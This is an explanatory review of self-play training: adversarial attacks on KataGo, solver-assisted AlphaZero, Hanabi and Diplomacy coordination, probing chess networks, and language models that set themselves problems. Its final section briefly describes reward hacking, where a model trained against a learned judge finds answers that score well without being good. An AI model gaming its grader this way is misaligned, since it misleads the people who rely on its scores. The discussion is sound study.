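Training on human games might not have fixed the problem, because people rarely build such rings either, and a library of their games would probably contain few examples. A human player can see that a surrounded ring is in danger by applying the ordinary rules for capturing stones. KataGo appears to have learned something narrower that works for most groups but fails for rings.

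From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker was soon losing nearly every game, but after the researchers trained it further, it found a slightly different ring that KataGo misjudged.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested stronger defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In another, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and combines the results, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. KataGo's developer had suspected that relying on small patches made the program vulnerable. Each result in the table is against a new attacker trained to beat that defence.

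| Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| More practice (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

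*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, gives the 27% figure. Some defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the version with nine rounds of practice in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. But none of the defences made KataGo safe, and the attackers usually took a small fraction of the computing that had gone into their target.

The transformer result rules out the convolutional network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since training only against an opponent that chooses moves the same way does little to encourage exploration. They can't exclude a more general problem with neural networks, and they didn't test a program trained on human games alone.

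The researchers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it could normally recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. That rule almost never changes which move is best, so this is probably another situation that comes up too rarely in self-play for KataGo to learn how to handle it.

Protecting KataGo against any particular attack took little computing. Finding enough different attacks was harder, and in the nine-round experiment the search took 18 times as much computing as the defence. A faster way of finding them might therefore make this kind of training work.

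### Connect Four and Chomp: comparing with perfect play

In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the best move in every position, which allows a test that doesn't depend on finding a clever opponent. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained their own version of AlphaZero on two such games.

One was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, which starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top left square loses.

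Every Chomp position is either winning or losing for the player about to move. The solver labels each position $s$ with its Grundy number,

$$g(s) = \text{the smallest whole number that is not } g(s') \text{ for any position } s' \text{ one move away}$$

A position with no moves left gets the number 0. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its number is 0, so the right play from a winning position is to leave the opponent a position numbered 0.

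On square boards, the first player can win easily by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in whichever of the two the opponent didn't play. AlphaZero played the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards correctly. On boards one column wider than they were tall, where this strategy isn't available, it got the first move wrong.

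Kong and colleagues then gave AlphaZero some help from the solver by adding a term to its training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solver}}$$

The new term is small when the network gives high probability to the moves the solver ranks highest, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Everything else, including the search and the self-play games, is unchanged. The solver's answers are neither human examples nor self-generated experience.

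| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Perfect games out of 60 | Best moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver | 84.9% | 0 | 77% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 | 50% |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver | 94.8% | 34 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 | 40% |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver | 100% | 60 | 83% |

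The solver made a big difference in Chomp and a modest one in Connect Four, where the first mistake came about four moves later on average but no game was perfect. Kong and colleagues suggest that the lesson is clearer in Chomp because a correct move often removes much of the board, while a Connect Four position can have several plausible moves whose consequences appear much later.

The 10×11 results show KataGo's problem on a small scale. With the solver's help, the program played all 60 full games perfectly. When started from 35 random positions, it chose a best move in only 29. Perfect play from the usual start never reaches most positions, so the program had little practice in them.

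The network learned some wrong lessons from the results of its training games. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver counted as lost, because the opponent failed to take advantage. Each of those games taught the network that a lost position was a good one. With help from the solver, this share rose to 17%.

Some of the "mistakes" counted in these percentages may be moves that still win but take longer, because the Connect Four solver gives a higher score to faster wins. The experiment was also small, with three training runs for each version and no test of more search or a different network. It shows that self-play can leave errors in games far simpler than Go, but DeepMind's own system, with its much larger training budget, might not make the same ones.

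### Hanabi: partners who use a different code

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Good teams use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, "this card is red" might mean "play this card now" if both partners know the convention.

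Sokota and colleagues also trained Ataraxos to play Hanabi. With two players it averaged 24.65 points and scored a perfect 25 in 77.5% of games. Its results improved with each additional player that used search. But all the players were copies of the same program, so they shared the same conventions for interpreting each other's moves.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested a leading self-play method that scored about 24 points in two-player games. When they paired programs from separate training runs, the average fell below 3 because each run had developed its own signalling conventions.

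Their remedy, *other-play*, stops a program from relying on arbitrary codes. The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so nothing about the game makes red a better signal for "play" than blue. During training, other-play shuffles the colours that one of the partners sees. If $J$ is the team's score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling, the program learns to maximise

$$E_\phi\big[\,J(\pi,\ \phi(\pi))\,\big]$$

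A code based on red breaks down when the partner's red is really blue, so only codes that survive the shuffle are worth learning.

In a game that shows the effect, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns the full point with a copy of the program but usually nothing with an unfamiliar partner. Other-play shuffles the nine identical levers, so players who choose among them match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The program therefore learns to pull the tenth lever, as will any other program trained this way.

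In Hanabi, other-play combined with an extra training task raised the average score between separately trained programs to about 22. In a small test with 20 people, the other-play program averaged about 16 points and the ordinary self-play program about 9, a large improvement without any human data. A gap remains because other-play can only remove arbitrary codes. In the cyclist example, it would shuffle left and right, score one half whatever it did, and be unable to discover which side the locals use.

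### Overcooked: partners who make mistakes

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it without blocking each other. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied a simplified version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Programs trained by self-play did extremely well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. They had learned to play with a partner who always moves at the right moment, but people hesitate, take detours and stand in the way.

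The researchers recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and then used it as the partner in reinforcement learning. Programs trained this way generally worked better with real people. Although the imitation network was poor at the cooking task, it gave the learning program practice with a partner that played like a person.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to work with people without using the recordings. They first trained a set of self-play programs from different random starts and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained the new program to work with all of them. It scored higher with people than a program trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it as a partner.

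So the human recordings in Overcooked mostly supplied varied, imperfect partners, which a program can generate for itself because the kitchen limits the number of sensible ways to make soup. A partner's habits are at worst unfamiliar, and a flexible program can adjust to them.

### Diplomacy: human conventions that self-play didn't find

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They can't make much progress without help from a neighbour, so they constantly have to judge whom to support and trust. The simpler "no-press" version allows no messages, so players signal their intentions through their moves.

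In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, David Wu (who created KataGo) and colleagues trained a program to play Diplomacy without human data. It became superhuman in a popular two-player variant, as the theory predicts for a two-player zero-sum game.

In the full game of Diplomacy, a program's results depended on which other programs were playing. When one program trained from scratch played with six that had learned from human games, it won less than an equal share. A program with human training did even worse among six trained from scratch. The researchers took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, and warned that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play.

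Later programs stayed close to human play on purpose. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), from the same group, describes Diplodocus. It first trains a network $\tau$ to imitate human moves, and then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

This is nearly the same formula as in Ataraxos's search, but there the penalty kept the program close to its own network, and here it keeps it close to people. The best policy under this formula is

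$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the second is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program plays the second move about 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it almost always plays the second move. Raising $\lambda$ makes the program more predictable to human players but less likely to choose higher-value moves that people rarely play. Diplodocus varies $\lambda$ during its calculations, partly because some opponents play more like the average person than others.

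In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Human data gave them a good idea of what the other six players would do and how those players would interpret a move. Reinforcement learning improved on that, so the human data didn't limit them to human-level play.

The full game also allows private messages, and here a program needs human data for a more basic reason. Programs that communicated only with each other could develop their own language, but human players wouldn't understand it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Meta's Cicero, which combined planning of this kind with a language model trained on human text and on messages from real games. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more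 than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

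## What the trained systems know, and what people have learned from them

Programs that learned Diplomacy by playing only each other settled on conventions that people don't share. In Go and chess, self-taught programs rediscovered much of what people already knew, then played moves that professionals have since copied. It's harder to tell whether the programs also have knowledge that people can't use, partly because a neural network stores what it has learned as millions of unlabelled numbers.

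### Corner sequences and ladders

Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded which corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played during its three-day run and looked at sample games from different stages.

| Hours of training | What the games contained |
|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy captures, much like a human beginner's |
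| 10 | A weak move in the most common corner sequence |
| 19 | The basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive |
| 47 | The "3-3 invasion" as the most common corner sequence, which professionals also play |
| 70 | A balanced game with several fights, won by half a point |

Five joseki that professionals use turned up during AlphaGo Zero's training. The paper's timeline shows when each first occurred, which is weak evidence by itself because a short sequence can turn up by chance in millions of games. How often the program played each sequence is more informative, and by that measure it adopted the 3-3 invasion and later replaced it with a variation that professionals hadn't known. Unlike Move 37, which was a single move in one game, this variation became a regular part of the program's play.

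AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go in the order people do. It was late to understand ladders, probably because a ladder's result can depend on one stone at the far side of the board. A person can follow the zigzag of threats and escapes by repeating the same simple step, but a network has to recognise the whole pattern at once or leave a very long line of moves to the search.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero's network

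A program can play the same move as a person for a different reason, so researchers have also looked inside the network. One method is *probing*, which means training a simple model to read a concept from a network's internal state. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probing to look for human chess concepts.

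When AlphaZero's network processes a chess position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{c}$ the probe's estimate of the concept. The team fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and tested them on new positions. They kept the probes simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself, even if the network did not represent it.

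Some of the concepts were plain facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8. For concepts measured on a scale, the score was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

The team also trained probes on the raw board for comparison. The board already contains every fact about the position, so a layer can only make some of that information easier to read.

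The probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network was 64,000 steps into its million-step training. Early in training, they detected almost nothing. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. The network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead before the tree search starts. A second training run gave very similar results.

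Some concepts, including several to do with pawns, never became easy to read. Others, such as threats, were clearest in early layers and faded in later ones. The network may use them as intermediate steps and then discard them, or store them in a form that a simple probe can't read.

McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from human concepts. The number of pieces began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The worth of each type of piece ended up close to the figures in beginners' books.

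Kramnik reached similar conclusions from the games alone, before seeing these results. He studied samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, and that the version at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it handled king safety better. This agreement makes it less likely that the probe results were an artifact of the method.

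### What a successful probe doesn't prove

A probe may detect something that usually accompanies the concept, rather than the concept itself. Testing it on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there. For example, KataGo misjudged ringed groups, but a probe for "this group is safe" would probably have scored well on ordinary games, where such rings are rare, and nobody would have noticed the flaw.

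A concept can be readable in the program without affecting its moves. One test is to change the concept and see whether the moves change, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is shielding its own king. Moving the queen so that the opponent can't capture it puts the king in check and changes many other features of the position.

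Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, avoided this problem by changing the network's activations instead of the board. They found the direction that corresponded to a strategic theme and pushed the activations along it. AlphaZero's network then solved more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was largest for the themes that could be read from the network most accurately. This is decent evidence that the network uses at least some of these concepts.

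A probe's errors can also be misleading, because some reflect real disagreements between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors for Stockfish's evaluation and found 12 positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search plays out the exchange, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

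### AlphaZero's openings and five centuries of human ones

The study also compared AlphaZero's training with the history of chess. Most of the earliest recorded games start with the king's pawn moving two squares, and players gradually took up other first moves. AlphaZero instead started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and then dropped the bad ones.

The team measured this with entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of each first move. $2^H$ is the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same variety. This number rose from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century for people, and fell from 20 to about 7 or 8 for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's final figure is somewhat inflated because the noise in its training games keeps a little probability on every move.

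Chance affects which reply a training run comes to prefer in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening. Black has two main replies, a traditional pawn move and the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly worse until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Of four training runs, two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move more than 85%. The two replies are about equally good in theory, so a run's preference for one is weak evidence that it is better. But two runs settled on the Berlin without the long delay seen in human chess, which fits the view that people had underrated it.

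### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues went looking for concepts that people don't already have. Their method had four steps:

1. Collect difficult positions, by taking those where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that the tree search chose with lines it rejected. Find a list of weights $v$, mostly zeros, that separates them at every step $t$. In simplified form, $v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} > v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$. The inequality is reversed for a plan that avoids something.
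3. Check that the concept is teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions of this kind. It trained on some examples and then tried new ones.
4. Check that the concept is novel, by testing whether $v$ is easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves fewer than 2%.

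The novelty test compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it can't show that no player has ever had the idea. In one example, White's bishop provokes a pawn near Black's king into advancing, then retreats to a square it could have reached directly. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people already play provocative bishop moves like this. The part that may be new comes later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continues developing. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but lost if it hasn't. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle moved the bishop straight to its final square.

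Four leading grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and the number of puzzles in each phase.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
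| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But two of them gained only one or two puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. There was also no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the student network, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't do the same for the grandmasters, who may have learned what AlphaZero's moves tend to look like without learning any particular concept. Kramnik also had a head start because he had already helped to study AlphaZero.

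A "correct" answer here means AlphaZero's move. Some grandmasters mentioned that move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson, but afterwards rejected its move in a new puzzle on the same concept. The players' comments show that they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them, even plans they called "not natural". The study didn't test whether they played better chess as a result.

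### Professional Go after AlphaGo

There is far more evidence from Go, where professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo choose its own move in every position and scored the player's move as

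$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

with win rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player scores 97.

Average quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17, when AlphaGo beat the best players and strong programs became publicly available. The band around the line on the graph shows the uncertainty in the average, not the spread among players. Some readers mistook it for the spread and concluded that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the past. The blogger Karlsson made this mistake and later acknowledged it.

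The team measured a game's novelty by how early its sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the database. After 2016–17, players began leaving known sequences earlier, although the growing database should have pushed the first new move later. The quality of these new moves also changed. The table shows their average quality in percentage points, compared with other moves before AI.

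| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The first new move in a game used to lose a player about 0.6 points on average, and now it loses only about 0.1. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty". The table gives this little support, because each game has only one first new move, and that move is still slightly worse than the others on average. Nearly all the improvement came from the other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

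Go players learned more from open-source AI programs than from AlphaGo's games alone. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between human and AI moves shrank only slightly after AlphaGo's games appeared, but markedly once players had open-source programs that let them see the reasoning behind a move. This improvement was mostly in the first 50 moves of a game.

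### Better judgement or memorised moves?

Professionals could have improved simply by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games have left every known sequence, but quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
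- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised line would no longer apply. These improved too.
- They counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Players still made them earlier than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from AI games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's rise, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

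These checks make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole-board sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation of smaller patterns. A player can memorise the best play in one corner and use it in a game whose other three corners are new, and a move that isn't KataGo's first choice may still have come from a program.

Professionals have clearly memorised a lot of corner play. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a corner pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before, but its share reached 18.7% shortly after Leela, the first strong program players could use themselves, came out in February 2017.

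Choi and colleagues also found that players now spend less time on these patterns and more on later moves, as you would expect if they had prepared the patterns at home. This makes the second of Shin and colleagues' tests harder to interpret, because players with more time left should choose better moves later even if their understanding hasn't changed.

*The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) similarly found that professionals' agreement with AI moves rose sharply for the first 50 moves of a game and much more slowly for later moves. Copying therefore probably explains much of the change in the opening, but the better replies to unexpected moves suggest that players' judgement also improved.

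The top tenth of professionals shifted to the new patterns more than the bottom tenth did. Choi and colleagues argue that a program doesn't explain why a pattern works, so only a very strong player can understand it and follow it up correctly. This is plausible, though the best players may also spend more time studying with the programs.

### More uniform openings

The new patterns have displaced many others. The four most popular corner patterns made up 8–13% of those played before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen corners followed the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

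In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found a much smaller effect in 118,348 games played since 1600. Variety in the first two moves reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo existed. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived, and after a burst of change in 2018, openings went back to shifting as slowly as before. The two studies are compatible because the first two moves usually only claim a corner each, while Choi and colleagues looked at the fighting inside a corner, where the programs had more to change.

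Players also followed authority before there were strong programs. Beheim describes a move that became popular in the early 1990s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups of players with more experience of AI feedback used a narrower range of openings, with a correlation of −0.59. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of chess experts agreed that heavy use of AI had reduced differences in style. Self-taught programs can't be the only cause, because players were already preparing with engines built on human knowledge long before AlphaZero.

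Uniform openings don't necessarily lead to simpler games. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how entangled a Go position is. They placed a stone at random, used KataGo to see how the likely ownership of each area changed, and repeated this many times. A position has high "tension" if several groups and areas shift together, so that a single move can affect all of them.

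Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019. General improvement can't explain the rise, because higher-ranked players' games have less tension. Learning from AlphaGo can't explain all of it, because the rise began around 2008, before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that this coincides with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, who had less reason to copy them. The later surge fits the arrival of AlphaGo better. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as the engines do, but their error rate climbs as the fights accumulate, while the engines' error rate seems to stay low.

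## Language models trained on problems and answers they generate

Language models usually begin reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, most of it written by humans. AlphaGo Zero instead began with random weights.

Several teams describe their language models as learning from "zero" data. The phrase can mean that nobody showed the model worked solutions, that nobody wrote its problems, or that it never saw human text. So far, the systems that use less human input have been weaker, but they have also been much smaller.

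### No worked solutions: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model would try.

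For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives an answer 1 point if the final result matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. (A separate reward covers laying out the reasoning and the answer as instructed.) The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

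Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The model has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 tries has only a 15% chance of containing a success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got its first successes from pretraining, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, let the base model produce plausible solutions for selection by reinforcement learning.

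On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human contestant scored much lower.

The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged by itself, but it probably also owes something to pretraining, since people write "wait" when they spot a mistake. Both accuracy and length jumped when the team doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

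DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To turn it into a usable product, called DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of its correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, and another model rewrote the rest to match. DeepSeek trained the base model on the rewritten solutions before starting reinforcement learning again.

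| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Coding contest rating | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| Base model after rewritten examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

The first and third rows come close to comparing reinforcement learning with and without a warm start, a comparison missing from the AlphaGo Zero paper. The model without a warm start did better at contest mathematics but worse at contest programming, which only partly supports the idea that human examples hold a model back.

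This comparison is confounded too. The examples were DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions in a human style, so the warm start passed on some of what reinforcement learning had already found. The second model was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its scores, and its answers had a lower length limit than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did by the end of training.

### No human problems: Absolute Zero

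DeepSeek still had to supply its model with questions, including 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own. The same model is both a proposer that invents small programming puzzles and a solver that attempts them.

Every puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program returns the second-largest number in a list. For the input [4, 9, 7], it returns 7. Hiding one of the three parts makes a puzzle:

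| Type | The solver sees | The solver must find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output, 7 | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives 7 | Runs the program on the suggested input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on examples, including hidden ones |

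In the abduction puzzle, [7, 8] is as good an answer as [4, 9, 7], so the check has to run the program instead of comparing the inputs. An advantage of using code as a source of problems is that Python works out the answer, so the proposer doesn't have to.

Before using a puzzle, the system runs the program to check that it works, rejects it if it uses certain risky software packages, and runs it again to check that the output stays the same. The system stores valid puzzles and gives the proposer a few of them each time it writes a new one, with an instruction to write something different. The store started with a single program, which returned its input.

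The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the solver can sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring puzzles of moderate difficulty. AlphaProof's designers also steered training away from problems the system had mastered or kept failing.

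The table compares models with 7 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family but not all from the same variant. The scores are averages over three programming tests and six mathematics tests.

| Model | Human-curated problems in reinforcement learning | Code | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, starting from that model | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
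| CodeR1, trained on code | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Oat-Zero, trained on mathematics | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

Absolute Zero had the best overall average of the models that Zhao and colleagues compared because it did fairly well at both programming and mathematics. It led in programming by only 0.3 points, and models trained on people's mathematics problems were still better at mathematics.

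Surprisingly, training on programming puzzles raised a model's mathematics score by 15 points. One likely explanation is that the pretrained model already had more mathematical ability than its scores reflected, and practice at step-by-step reasoning helped it use that ability. The differences between base models are consistent with this explanation. The same loop added 5.7 points to the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and 13.2 points to that of a 14-billion-parameter one. It added only 3.2 points to that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 4.5 from reinforcement learning on problems supplied by people. The Llama version also occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment" and cite as a reason for more safety work.

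### When the model also marks the answers

Answers to a programming puzzle can be checked by running them in Python, but essays can't be checked this way, and neither, in general, can answers to a mathematics problem that a model has just made up. R-Zero, a system from 2025, uses voting instead. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model writes questions, another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

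Voting works when errors are scattered. If six attempts out of ten give 12 and the others give four different numbers, 12 is probably right. But if the model misunderstands the question in the same way six times, the vote rewards the wrong answer, and training makes the misunderstanding more common. KataGo's training had a similar weakness because the program and its opponent misjudged the same positions.

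A learned judge can also score open-ended writing. However, DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because a model trained for a long time against one tends to find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A fixed judge may also be unable to tell good answers from better ones once the model improves.

J-Zero therefore trains the judge along with the rest of the system. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The Solver is trained to raise its score, while the Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver's average score is low. A penalty discourages repetitive tasks. The Solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most.

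The Judge can't usefully learn from its own scores, so Chu and colleagues give it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer built by splitting the task into parts ranks above one the Solver wrote in one pass.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It rated the Solver's answer better than the Challenger's 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later, when the tasks were harder. It rated the answer built from parts better 21% of the time at first, so most of those early labels were wrong by its ratings. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%.

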